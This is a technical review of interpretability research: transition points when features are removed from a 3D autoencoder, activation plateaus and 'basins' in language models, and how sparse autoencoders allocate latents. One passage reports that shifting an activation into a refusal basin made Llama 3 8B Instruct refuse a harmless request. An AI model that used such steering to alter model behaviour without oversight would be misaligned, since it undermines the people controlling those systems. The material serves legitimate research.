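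Miao and colleagues suspect that training turns a continuous feature into an on-off one by adjusting its direction mainly to suit the points where the feature is strongest. A feature whose presence at first rises steadily along an axis would come to represent the strong end specifically, and other features would take over the rest of the axis.

Interference is an alternative explanation, but it seems insufficient by itself. In a crowded network, a weakly present feature is easy to confuse with noise, so training might favor features that are either clearly present or clearly absent. But networks mostly superimpose sparse, less important features, and position matters on every input, so position should be among the last features to be affected.

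The product rule gives the same two terms for any activation of this form, including one in which position is a continuous coordinate, so the equation doesn't establish this account. The second term explains why strong presences have more influence on a direction, but not why intermediate presences should become rare.

The experiments also examined only a fully trained network. Evidence for the account would have to come from training, such as a finding that features begin with a continuous range of presences that then narrows. Miao and colleagues suggest future work on gradients in toy models.

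Their explanation for the central peak is based on the first term. The loss changes fastest near the transition point, so training adjusts presences near it most strongly. Training raises the presence on inputs that need the feature and lowers it on inputs that don't, which moves both states away from the transition. If they end up equally far from it on average, the transition lies halfway between them, at t = 0.5.

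But both states can be far from the transition without being equally far from it. In the earlier formula, t* is 0.5 only when the presence is twice the level c, but a presence of four times c is also far from the transition. Miao and colleagues assume that the two distances are roughly equal when averaged over many transition points.

Noise could supply the missing reason. Dora-VAE trains with random noise in its vectors, so the decoder has to distinguish a feature from noise, like the detector in the signal detection rule. If the decoder placed its cut-off by that rule, the transition point would be

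$$t^* = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{s^2}{m^2}\,\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

where m is the feature's strength, s is the noise in its reading and p is the share of vectors on which it is present. For a feature present on 1 per cent of vectors, the transition point is 0.49 if the noise is a twentieth of the feature's strength and 0.32 if it is a fifth. Strong features would have central transitions without any special protection. However, the rule gives late transitions only for features present on more than half of the vectors, so it can't easily account for a late group as large as the early one.

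### Plateaus in language models

Language models also respond unevenly to changes in their activations. The early studies, from 2024, moved a whole activation toward another point and measured the output along the way, rather than removing individual features.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, took an activation from near the start of the smallest GPT-2 model, at the last token of a short text, and rotated it in a random direction without changing its length. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, and then they changed quickly. When the starting point was instead a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions began to change immediately. The region around a real activation where predictions barely change is called an activation plateau.

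One proposed explanation for the plateau is error correction. A network that computes with overlapping features needs to suppress small false readings, or interference would build up from layer to layer. A random rotation spreads small changes over many inactive features, so suppressing those changes would keep the output nearly flat.

The evidence has other possible explanations. A reader commenting on the post argued that similar results would appear without superposition, as long as the model behaves correctly and represents features as directions. Heimersheim and Mendel warned that GPT-2 might behave oddly on unfamiliar activations. They had also found that rotating toward another real activation ended the plateau sooner than rotating in a random direction. Two months later, an update to the post expressed less confidence in this finding, because differences in the baseline might explain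 most of it.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied the residual stream, the activation that a language model passes from layer to layer. They moved it in a straight line from its value on one real prompt to its value on another. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in" instead of "very", the output barely changed, then jumped, then barely changed again. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", in an otherwise identical sentence, the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different stable regions, while similar prompts probably share one.

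They then repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The median curve was close to a straight line in untrained models. It became more sharply S-shaped during training, and larger models had sharper curves than smaller ones. The plateaus therefore result from training rather than from the architecture alone. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

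In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from autoencoder latents and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. This is a reason for caution about the Dora-VAE experiment, since subtracting part of a latent also creates an activation that the network did not produce itself.

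### Later studies of plateaus

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 Large that produce the plateaus. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. They then fixed the output of one type of component at its average while moving the activation between two prompts. Fixing the MLP blocks, which process each token separately, eliminated the plateaus, while fixing the attention blocks, which pass information between tokens, had little effect. As in the earlier work, some pairs of prompts gave nearly straight curves.

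A sharp transition can therefore build up over many layers that each contribute a little. So the shape of a curve depends on how much of the network lies between the change and the measurement, and one can't directly compare the sharpness of curves from Dora-VAE and from a language model.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured something close to a transition point. They rotated activations in Gemma 2 9B toward a chosen direction and recorded the "plateau-breaking angle", the smallest rotation at which the change in a late layer exceeded a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive one. The directions included contrastive ones, computed as the average difference between matched prompts such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and the decoder directions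 of the autoencoder latents most active on a sample of text.

They wanted to know whether a model is more sensitive to a single feature than to a mixture of two. If it responds only to the size of a change, an equal mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as either direction alone, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to each. If each feature has its own threshold, the mixture has to go further because it only partly matches either feature. They described the result with an exponent p. After the adjustment, an equal mixture has to go

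$$2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}$$

times as far as a single direction. A value of 2 means no difference, and in the limit of very large p the mixture has to go 41 per cent further.

The average exponent was 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.28 for autoencoder latents, so mixtures had to go about 6 and 4 per cent further. Random directions and other controls averaged between 2.03 and 2.05, so their mixtures had to go at most 1 per cent further. The result for contrastive directions held in five other language models. In a toy network with known features, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell toward 2 as the researchers rotated away from them. Imperfect directions could therefore make the effect in language models look smaller than it is.

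This supports the idea that networks treat feature directions specially, although the effect is modest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that plateaus might reflect a general robustness learned in training rather than error correction.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the space around activations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They moved activations around a circle and measured how much several layers stretched or compressed each part of it. Real activations sat in regions of compression ("basins"), and pairs of real activations usually had a barrier of strong stretching between them. Artificial activations with matching statistics generally shared one basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real pairs from artificial ones almost perfectly.

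Some basins correspond to recognizable features. Along the direction associated with refusing a request, Llama 3 8B Instruct often had two basins, one containing activations from refusals and the other from compliant answers. Moving the activation for the first token of a harmless answer into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse.

English, Chinese and Greek also had separate basins. Finlayson and colleagues used these to switch the model from English to Chinese by adding a vector to its activations. On text from outside the tuning set, the best fixed strength for the vector produced 74.8 per cent Chinese tokens. Choosing the strength separately for each activation, so that the activation landed in the Chinese basin, raised this to 77.9 per cent. This suggests that the distance to another basin varies between inputs.

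### Whether anyone has found two groups in a language model

None of these studies reports two groups of transition points. The basins for refusal and compliance are two stable states separated by a boundary, while Miao and colleagues' two groups describe where the boundary falls across many removals. A model could have two basins along every feature direction and still show only one group of transition points, if the boundary always fell at the same relative position.

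The published summaries would also tend to hide two groups. Janiak and colleagues plot the median curve over many pairs of prompts. They mention that the location of the jump might vary between curves at first and become more concentrated during training, but they don't measure this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim take the median response over 30 inputs before finding the plateau-breaking angle, so each direction in a pair has one angle instead of a distribution across inputs.

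Another difference is that Miao and colleagues remove a feature that is already present, whereas most of the language-model studies add a direction or move toward another activation. To look for the same pattern in a language model, researchers would need to remove individual latents from its activations in steps, record each latent's transition point on thousands of inputs, and compare high-impact with low-impact removals within each latent. The public Gemma Scope autoencoders would be a convenient starting point, but Janiak and colleagues noted an exception for Gemma, so it would be worth including another model family.

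## Does the model move interference onto less important features?

Miao and colleagues explain their two groups of transition points in five steps:

1. Training pushes a feature's "on" and "off" states away from the transition, which puts the transition of high-impact removals near the center.
2. A single latent's low-impact transitions peak away from the center instead of spreading more widely around it. They "speculate" that something adds an offset to the feature's presence or subtracts one from it.
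3. The autoencoder doesn't cause the offset, so the offset must already be in Dora-VAE's vectors. Their main text says they can "reasonably conclude" this, while the appendix states it without a hedge.
4. The offset is interference from other active features. They "hypothesize" this.
5. Dora-VAE directs more of the interference onto low-impact features, and does so separately for each input. They again "speculate".

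### Why the transition would be central

Step 1 supplies the baseline, because the low-impact peaks are shifted only if transitions would otherwise be central. Step 1 also assumes that the two states end up about equally far from the transition.

The shape of the gradient partly supports this assumption. Suppose the host's output error depends on a feature's presence α as

$$E(\alpha) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\alpha - 0.5)/0.1}}$$

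The error is close to 1 when the feature is absent and close to 0 when its presence is 1, with a sharp change around 0.5. The curve is about 50 times as steep at a distance of 0.3 from this transition as at a distance of 0.7. Training would therefore push the state nearer the transition much harder, which would tend to even out the two distances.

However, this treats the two states as equally common. The average latent in the main autoencoder is active on one vector in 64, so it is off 63 times as often as it is on. If the states stay at 0 and 1 and training moves only the level at which the decoder switches, the two pressures balance when the transition point is about 0.29. The central peak that Miao and colleagues observed therefore needs some further cause, such as a larger penalty for missing a feature than for falsely detecting one.

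Janiak and colleagues also found jumps near the middle in language models, even when they changed the activation after the seventh layer instead of the first. But they moved between the activations of two arbitrary prompts, and either could have been the starting point, so the jumps would average out near the middle whatever effect training had. Removing a feature from Dora-VAE is not symmetric in this way, because it starts from a real activation and ends at an artificial one.

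### From a shifted peak to an offset

Miao and colleagues argue that a weaker gradient would only make low-impact transition points more variable without moving their peak, so a shift in the peak needs another explanation. An offset that lowers a feature's presence makes the transition come earlier, because researchers have to remove less of the feature before the output changes. An offset that raises the feature's presence delays the transition.

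Offsets aren't the only possible cause. A feature whose presence is just above the decoder's switching level has an early transition even if nothing has changed its presence. A removal too small to cross any threshold can have a late transition, at about 0.71, because the output changes roughly in proportion to the fraction removed. Both kinds of removal would tend to have low impact, so the early and late groups could have separate causes.

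### Offsets that lower the impact

According to Miao and colleagues, a feature receives a large offset because its impact is low. The causation could also run the other way, with a large offset lowering the measured impact.

In an invented example that uses the error curve above, the autoencoder gives a feature a presence of 1, and researchers subtract the feature in steps. Something else in the activation adds a constant offset of 0.3 to the decoder's reading of the feature. The subtraction doesn't remove this offset, so the reading starts at 1.3 and ends at 0.3.

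| Offset | Reading at the start | Reading at the end | Impact | Transition point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| +0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| +0.45 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| −0.45 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.62 | 0.13 |

A positive offset lowers the impact because the decoder still partly detects the feature after the removal. A negative offset lowers it because some of the damage happened before the removal. Every row describes the same feature, equally important to the host, and no mechanism allocates interference. Yet the high-impact removal has a central transition, and the low-impact ones form two symmetric groups.

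Sorting by impact can split a single population in two. Suppose the offsets follow one bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The removals with an impact below 0.88 are those with an offset larger than 0.3 in either direction, about a third of the total. None of them has a transition point between 0.22 and 0.78, so they form two groups separated by a gap that comes entirely from the sorting.

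The example can explain why Miao and colleagues also saw two peaks before they sorted the removals only if large offsets are common. Offsets are also unlikely to explain most of the variation in impact. An offset would have to be about 0.72 to reduce the impact to a tenth of its full value, which would put the transition at 0.93 or 0.07. Much of the real variation probably comes from how strongly a latent is active and how many of a shape's vectors it is active on.

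The result also depends on the subtraction leaving the offset in place. If the autoencoder included an offset of +0.3 in its value for the feature, researchers would subtract the offset too, and the reading would fall from 1.3 to 0. The impact would then be 0.99 and the transition point 0.61. For an offset of −0.3, the impact would be 0.87 and the transition point 0.32, so a late transition would no longer go with a low impact.

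Miao and colleagues' explanation has the same difficulty. They say the offset is already in the vector when the autoencoder reads it, and they note that the autoencoder's encoder and decoder weights are very similar. An offset along a latent's direction would therefore normally be part of the autoencoder's reading, and the removal would take it out. Both explanations work only if the host's decoder reads the feature differently from the way the autoencoder does.

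### The test of the autoencoder

Miao and colleagues anticipated the objection that the autoencoder might cause the offset by misjudging presences. Impact plays no part in the autoencoder's training, but the autoencoder's errors could still vary in size with some property correlated with impact. They considered two candidates: a latent's average presence on the vectors where it is active, and its density, the share of a shape's vectors on which it is active.

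For each latent, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the transition point from these two properties and the logarithm of the impact. They then calculated a partial R² for each variable, which measures how much adding it improves a prediction already based on the other two. A value of 0.19 would normally mean that the variable accounts for 19 per cent of the variation the others leave unexplained. They averaged the results over latents that they had removed often enough:

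| Minimum removals per latent | Latents | Log impact | Average presence | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 0.188 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 | 128 | 0.181 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| 3,000 | 91 | 0.183 | 0.053 | 0.020 |
| 6,000 | 59 | 0.188 | 0.058 | 0.017 |

Impact predicts the transition point better than average presence or density does at every cut-off, so a simple linear relationship with either of those is unlikely to explain the shifts. Fitting each latent separately was sensible because low impact goes with early transitions for some latents and late ones for others, and the two trends would partly cancel in a pooled regression.

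The test can't rule out the autoencoder more generally, because impact and the transition point come from the same curve. Miao and colleagues also normalized the curve by dividing it by impact, and they used impact to sort the removals. Anything that changes where a removal starts or ends will change both impact and the transition point, so impact has an advantage over predictors measured separately.

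Suppose the true presence is 1 but the autoencoder records 0.7. Removing the recorded amount leaves a presence of 0.3. On the error curve above, the impact falls to 0.87 and the transition moves to 0.68. Impact would predict the transition point well, so the regression would seem to show that the autoencoder wasn't the cause, even though it caused both changes. This kind of error explains only the late group. If the autoencoder records 1.3, the transition moves to 0.39 but the impact stays at 0.99.

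A linear regression also misses nonlinear errors. Miao and colleagues justify using one by arguing that the autoencoder's structure is simple, so a property that affects its errors should do so roughly linearly. But BatchTopK's cut-off is a sharp nonlinearity. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove that this type of encoder can't infer sparse presences accurately even when an accurate solution exists. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* makes a related argument that using one encoder for all inputs conflicts with finding the best description of each input.

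The regression leaves out the most direct control, the autoencoder's error on the vectors involved. If the main autoencoder's relative error of 0.355 is a ratio of lengths, and eight latents contribute equally in perpendicular directions, the part of a vector that the autoencoder misses is about as long as one latent's contribution.

If the missing part pointed in a random direction among the 64 dimensions, it would typically shift a given latent's reading by only about 13 per cent of the latent's contribution. Larger shifts would require errors that tend to align with particular latents. There is some reason to expect structured errors. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear transformation of the input could predict a large fraction of the error in language-model autoencoders. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that each autoencoder design builds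 in assumptions about how a model encodes features, so different designs may find different features.

Miao and colleagues have already trained autoencoders that could help settle this. With 512 latents, the relative error fell from 0.507 with four active latents per vector to 0.355 with eight and 0.187 with sixteen. They reported reconstruction quality and similarity across training runs for these autoencoders, but not transition points. If the low-impact peaks moved toward the center as the error fell, the autoencoder would probably be responsible for part of the shift. If the peaks stayed in place, that would support an offset in the host.

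### Why each latent has its own side

On a single vector, ordinary interference is typically about a third of a feature's presence, enough to produce the offsets in the example. But each ablation-response curve combines an average of 64 vectors. If the interference on those vectors were independent, it would largely cancel, leaving an average offset of about 0.04. The whole curve can be substantially offset only if the interference has the same sign on most of the vectors.

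The interference also has to push in the same direction on different shapes. If a latent's offset were positive on some shapes and negative on others, its low-impact removals would form two peaks, one early and one late. Miao and colleagues found a single peak for each latent, so random interference doesn't fit their results, whether or not the model allocates it.

Features that often occur together could explain the single peak. Suppose latent A often occurs with a feature that adds 0.4 to its reading. On shapes with that feature, the error curve gives an impact of 0.73 and a transition at 0.84. On shapes without it, the impact is 0.99 and the transition is at 0.50. Suppose latent B often occurs with a feature that subtracts 0.4 from its reading. Its low-impact transitions are then at 0.16.

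Each latent then has a central high-impact peak and one off-center low-impact peak, and pooling the two latents gives an early and a late group. This reproduces the main pattern even though the directions are fixed and nothing selects which features receive interference.

Experiments with known features show that companions can shift a feature's reading consistently in one direction. In Prieto and colleagues' word network, other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81 per cent of the validation samples that contained it. When the input contained only "Beatles" or only a band member's surname, the network recovered almost none of that word's variance, but in ordinary passages it recovered more than half. If only the word's own contribution were removed, much of the reading would probably remain, like the positive offsets in the example.

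Something similar could happen in Dora-VAE if its latents divide a smooth curve into sections like those Goodfire describes. Near the edge of a section, two neighboring latents may both be active. Their directions would probably overlap, so removing one would leave some of the same positional information in the other.

However, training tends to give positive overlaps to features that often occur together, so companions of this kind mostly push upward. That would produce more late transitions than early ones, but Miao and colleagues describe the two groups as roughly symmetric. The early transitions would require either companions that push downward or weak presences close to the decoder's switching level.

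Networks learn negative overlaps, and Elimadi treats positive ones as the harmful kind. But training favors negative overlaps mainly between features that rarely occur together. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls interference between features that rarely or never occur together "incidental" and distinguishes it from "structural" interference. Incidental interference would seldom produce a consistent offset, because an inactive feature can't cause one.

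An offset also doesn't have to come from superposition. Dora-VAE's decoder uses all of a shape's vectors together, and these are partly redundant. If neighboring vectors provide evidence of a feature, the decoder may still detect it after researchers have removed it completely. That would lower the impact and delay the transition, as a positive offset would, even if no two feature directions overlapped.

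Miao and colleagues could check the interference hypothesis with data they already have. For each vector, the autoencoder gives a predicted offset for latent j:

$$\delta_j = \sum_{k \neq j} a_k\,(d_k \cdot d_j)$$

Here a_k is the value of another active latent and d_k is its decoder direction. If interference causes the shifts, removing the same latent should produce later transitions when the average δ_j is positive than when it is negative. A null result would be less informative, because the autoencoder's directions may not match the host's.

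### Whether the model chooses for each input

The proposal's most ambitious claim is that Dora-VAE estimates which features matter on each input and protects them from interference. Miao and colleagues illustrate this with a high-impact feature, a low-impact feature and other active features that interfere with both. They suggest that the model selects these other features so that most of the interference falls on the low-impact one.

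Dora-VAE's encoder may not have much freedom to move interference onto less important features, because the shape largely determines which features should be active. It has to record a point on an upper edge at the left of an object as such, even if this causes interference. But the encoder could adjust the presences, which are how strongly it stores each feature. If it can detect that the other active features will raise a feature's reading by 0.3, it could store that feature 0.3 weaker, and do so only where the feature matters. This is possible in principle because the encoder has several layers and was trained together with the decoder.

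The same latent has central transitions when its impact is high and off-center transitions when its impact is low. This is the best evidence that allocation is made separately for each input, because an allocation across the whole dataset would be the same for every input and so wouldn't explain the difference.

But a latent's strength and the other latents active with it also vary between inputs. The same offset shifts a weak presence proportionally more than a strong one, even if the model does nothing to protect strong ones. The impact of removing a latent rises with its average presence, so weak presences are probably overrepresented among the low-impact removals.

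Showing that the model itself moves interference onto less important features would require comparing inputs where a feature is equally present and appears with the same other features, but differs in importance. If there were less interference where the feature mattered more, geometry alone couldn't explain the difference. Miao and colleagues didn't make this comparison. They leave the question of what influences the redistribution to future work, so they don't claim to know how it happens.

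### Experiments that would decide

As of October 2026, there is no known independent replication of the Dora-VAE findings and no published reply to them. Miao and colleagues have released their code, which should make some of these tests fairly easy to run.

The word network of Prieto and colleagues has a linear encoder, so it can't adjust interference for each input. Researchers could use its activations to train a decoder with a sharper response, then remove words in steps and sort the removals by impact. If two off-center groups appeared among the low-impact removals, the pattern wouldn't require the network to adjust interference for each input.

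This network's true features are also known, and Prieto and colleagues suggest it as a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Repeating the removals with an autoencoder's directions and values instead of the true ones would show how far the autoencoder shifts the transition points.

To test whether a model moves interference onto less important features, researchers could train a small network with an extra signal that indicates which of two features has the higher loss weight on the current input. The encoder would need several layers to use this signal. They would then change only the signal while keeping the same features present. If the network moves interference, the error in each feature should fall when the signal marks that feature as more important and rise when it marks the other. A second network, trained without the signal, would show how large the errors are without this adjustment.

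Miao and colleagues have already added features to Dora-VAE's vectors, so they could test the same feature with different companions by adding each companion while keeping the original feature's presence fixed. Suppose a companion has a presence of 1.5 and overlaps with the feature by 0.2. Interference would add 0.3 to the reading, which on the error curve above would move the transition from 0.50 to 0.78. A companion with an overlap of -0.2 should move it to 0.22. Researchers should subtract the same amount of the original feature each time, because rerunning the autoencoder could change its estimate of that feature.

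This experiment would show whether companions cause offsets, but it wouldn't test the encoder's choices, because the researchers would select the companions. Testing those choices requires natural inputs matched for presence and companions, and a measure of importance that doesn't depend on the offset. One such measure would set the decoder's reading to its average value on vectors without the feature, instead of subtracting the autoencoder's estimate. In the invented example, the reading would then fall from 1.3 to 0, and the positive offset would no longer lower the impact.

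Miao and colleagues propose testing text and image models and two other 3D networks, PointNet++ and LION. Retraining Dora-VAE from different random starting points could also show whether a given feature's transitions are always early or always late.

If correlations in the data determine the offsets, features should often stay on the same side when the model is retrained, though the agreement might be modest. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* reports results for toy networks whose inputs were correlated only in pairs. The overlaps in separately trained networks had an average correlation of 0.47 for six features in two dimensions and 0.25 for 90 features in 30 dimensions. Researchers would therefore need many features and several retrained models to distinguish a stable pattern from chance.

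## Which features an autoencoder gives a latent to

All the removals in Dora-VAE involved features that already had a latent. Even a very wide autoencoder has no latent for some features, and its training loss largely determines which ones.

### What a latent is worth

Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with any other feature's direction. If the autoencoder has no latent for it, the reconstruction misses it completely, which adds α² to the squared error whenever the feature is active with presence α. Averaged over all inputs, the missing error is

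$$G = p \times \mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 \mid \text{active}]$$

where p is the feature's frequency. A perfect latent would remove all of this error, so G is the most that a latent for the feature can gain. Doubling a feature's strength therefore has the same effect on its claim to a latent as quadrupling its frequency.

A common, weak feature can have a larger gain than a rare, strong one. For example, a feature that is active on one input in ten with a presence of 1 has a gain of 0.1, while one that is active on one input in a thousand with a presence of 5 has a gain of 0.025. If there is room for one more latent, giving it to the common feature lowers the loss four times as much. The rare feature would need a presence of 10 to match the common feature's gain.

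The host's output may depend much more on the rare feature. Suppose leaving out the common feature adds 0.01 to the squared error of the output when that feature is active, and leaving out the rare one adds 25 when it is active. Averaged over all inputs, the increases are 0.001 and 0.025, so the rare feature matters 25 times as much to the output, but the autoencoder's loss is the same as before.

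The comparison changes when we measure gain per active slot. On an average input, the common feature uses a tenth of a slot and the rare one uses a thousandth, so their gains per slot equal their squared strengths, 1 and 25. If latents are scarce, the best features to cover are those with the highest frequency times squared strength, but if slots are scarce, squared strength matters more. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the gain from a feature of constant strength is p(α² − λ), and the rare feature overtakes the common one when λ is above about 0.76. The formula therefore predicts that a sparser autoencoder will favour rare, strong features more than a less sparse one does, but this is not a measured result.

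An L1 penalty also takes away a larger fraction of the gain from weak features, because it reduces the gain to p(α − λ/2)². At λ = 1, the gain from the common, weaker feature falls from 0.1 to 0.025, while the gain from the rare, stronger one falls only from 0.025 to 0.020.

The decoder's constant offset can supply a feature's average contribution on every input, which leaves less error for a latent to remove. If a feature has constant strength m and is active on a fraction p of inputs, the remaining error is m²p(1 − p). A latent can therefore remove no more error for a feature that is active on 90 per cent of inputs than for an equally strong one that is active on 10 per cent. Very frequent features need a latent mainly when their strength varies.

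### Rare concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured how a feature's frequency affects whether an autoencoder gives it a latent. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

To check whether a concept had a latent, the researchers gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the last token. The model wrote a description of what activated each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables.

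Templeton and colleagues found that common concepts nearly always had a latent and very rare ones did not. The chance of finding a latent for a concept passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents in use. For the largest autoencoder, which had about 12 million latents in use, that point was slightly below one occurrence in 12 million. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of latents in use, the curves relating frequency to the chance of finding a latent roughly coincided for the three autoencoders. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion latents in use.

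The dividing line was at a similar frequency in all four categories. If one category's features had been about three times as strong as another's, then under the gain formula its line would have been at roughly a tenth of the other's frequency. This suggests that the four categories have features of similar strength, which makes them a weak test of whether strength matters.

The test also has trouble separating Sonnet's allocation of capacity from the autoencoder's allocation of latents. Sonnet and the autoencoders trained on similar mixtures of text, so the same concepts were rare for both. If a rare concept has no latent, Sonnet may have given it little capacity, or the autoencoder may have left it out. London's boroughs provide some evidence that the autoencoder left concepts out. Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest autoencoder had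 identifiable latents for only about 60 per cent. However, Sonnet's ability to name a borough doesn't prove that its middle layer has a separate direction for it.

An autoencoder can represent a feature without having a single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The test could also miss a latent that exists but ranks sixth or lower on the test phrase.

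About 65 per cent of the latents in the 34-million-latent autoencoder were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2 per cent in the 1-million-latent autoencoder. Some of the inactive latents may have been rarely active rather than useless, since a latent that is active on one token in 12 million has a 43 per cent chance of being inactive throughout such a sample. Even so, training failed to use much of the larger autoencoder's extra width to represent more features.

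### New features or finer versions of old ones

When an autoencoder's width is doubled, some of the extra latents cover the features next in order of gain, but others describe information that the smaller autoencoder already had. Autoencoders therefore do not simply cover features in order of their gain.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, tested this by moving latents from one autoencoder to another. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. For each latent in a larger autoencoder, they found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. They called the latent "novel" if the cosine similarity was 0.7 or less and a "reconstruction" latent if it was higher. They then added latents from the autoencoder with 1,536 latents to the one with 768, one at a time:

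| Type of latent | Number | Lowered the error when added | Raised the error when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding reconstruction latents often raised the error because the smaller autoencoder already represented the same information, so the reconstruction overshot. Adding all 657 novel latents together reduced the error by almost 10 per cent. The full 1,536-latent autoencoder had an error 18 per cent lower than the 768-latent one, so the novel latents alone accounted for about half the improvement.

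One novel latent was active on the phrase "make sure". The latent with the closest direction in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.35 and was active on words such as "suggest" and "note". On inputs where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. Having a latent for the phrase therefore reduced the extra error but didn't eliminate it.

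About 43 per cent of the latents in this pair were novel, whereas Bussmann and Leask give about 35 per cent in their summary. Both figures depend on the cut-off, which Bussmann and Leask admit is somewhat arbitrary. A later extension of this work, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), uses a cut-off of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for two of the Gemma Scope autoencoders, so the proportions aren't comparable between models. Bussmann and Leask also didn't sort the novel latents by frequency, which would have shown whether the wider autoencoder covered the next most common features first.

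Some reconstruction latents are more specific versions of a single older one. The autoencoder with 768 latents had one for weekdays, while the one with 49,152 had separate latents for individual days. Other reconstruction latents combine several older ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* explains why with an example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can represent any coloured shape with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination, can represent the same information with only one active.

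Combinations can therefore take latents away from rare features. Suppose coloured shapes appear on 5 per cent of inputs and the penalty per active latent is 0.1. Replacing the six latents for single colours and shapes with nine for their combinations lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of those inputs. Averaged over all inputs, the reduction is 0.005, or about 0.0017 for each of the three extra latents. A latent for a new feature of strength 1 that is active on one input in a thousand would lower the average loss by only 0.0009. The combinations lower the loss more, although a researcher looking for the host's features would probably prefer the new feature.

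*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* describes a second autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions of the 49,152-latent one to see how common such combinations are. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents, of which an average of four were active for each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance of the directions, so many latents may contain something that the parts don't.

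Bussmann and Leask also built autoencoders only from latents that were novel relative to those already included, then retrained the decoder. One with 40,214 latents reconstructed GPT-2's activations better than the ordinary one with 98,304. This seems to be a much better use of latents, but these combined autoencoders also have many more latents active at once. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for a slightly wider ordinary autoencoder.

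A commenter on the post observed that an autoencoder of any one size splits some features too finely while missing others that are too rare. Both can happen at once because splitting a very common feature can reduce the loss more than representing a very rare one.

### When one feature takes many latents

A feature with several dimensions can take up even more latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model this as a problem of dividing N latents among features. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface, such as a circle, rather than lying along a single line. If feature i has frequency p_i and gets n_i latents, the total loss is

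$$L = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where L_i(n_i) is the average loss on the feature when it is active. This sum is exact only if each latent serves one feature and the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features violate both assumptions.

An ordinary feature with a single direction needs only one latent. If all features are of this kind and have strength 1, the best autoencoder with N latents gives one to each of the N most frequent features. If strengths differ, the latents go to the features with the highest frequency times squared strength, adjusted for the sparsity penalty.

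When a feature is a manifold, the loss may keep falling as the autoencoder gives it more latents. Michaud and colleagues trained small ReLU autoencoders on points from a circle. With more latents, each one covered a shorter arc, a pattern they call tiling. The loss kept falling slightly until dozens of latents covered the circle.

Suppose a manifold is active on a tenth of inputs and its loss falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents tiling it. Once it has 100 latents, adding another lowers the average loss by about 0.00005. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, this is more than the gain from using that latent to cover an ordinary feature of strength 1 that is active on fewer than one input in 20,000. Once the manifold has 10,000 latents, adding another is better only if the ordinary feature is active on fewer than one input in 20 million.

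In the general version of the model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\gamma)}$, and the loss on every feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$. A large γ means that frequencies drop off quickly, and a small β means that tiling keeps paying off for a long time. If β is larger than γ, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

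$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\gamma)}$$

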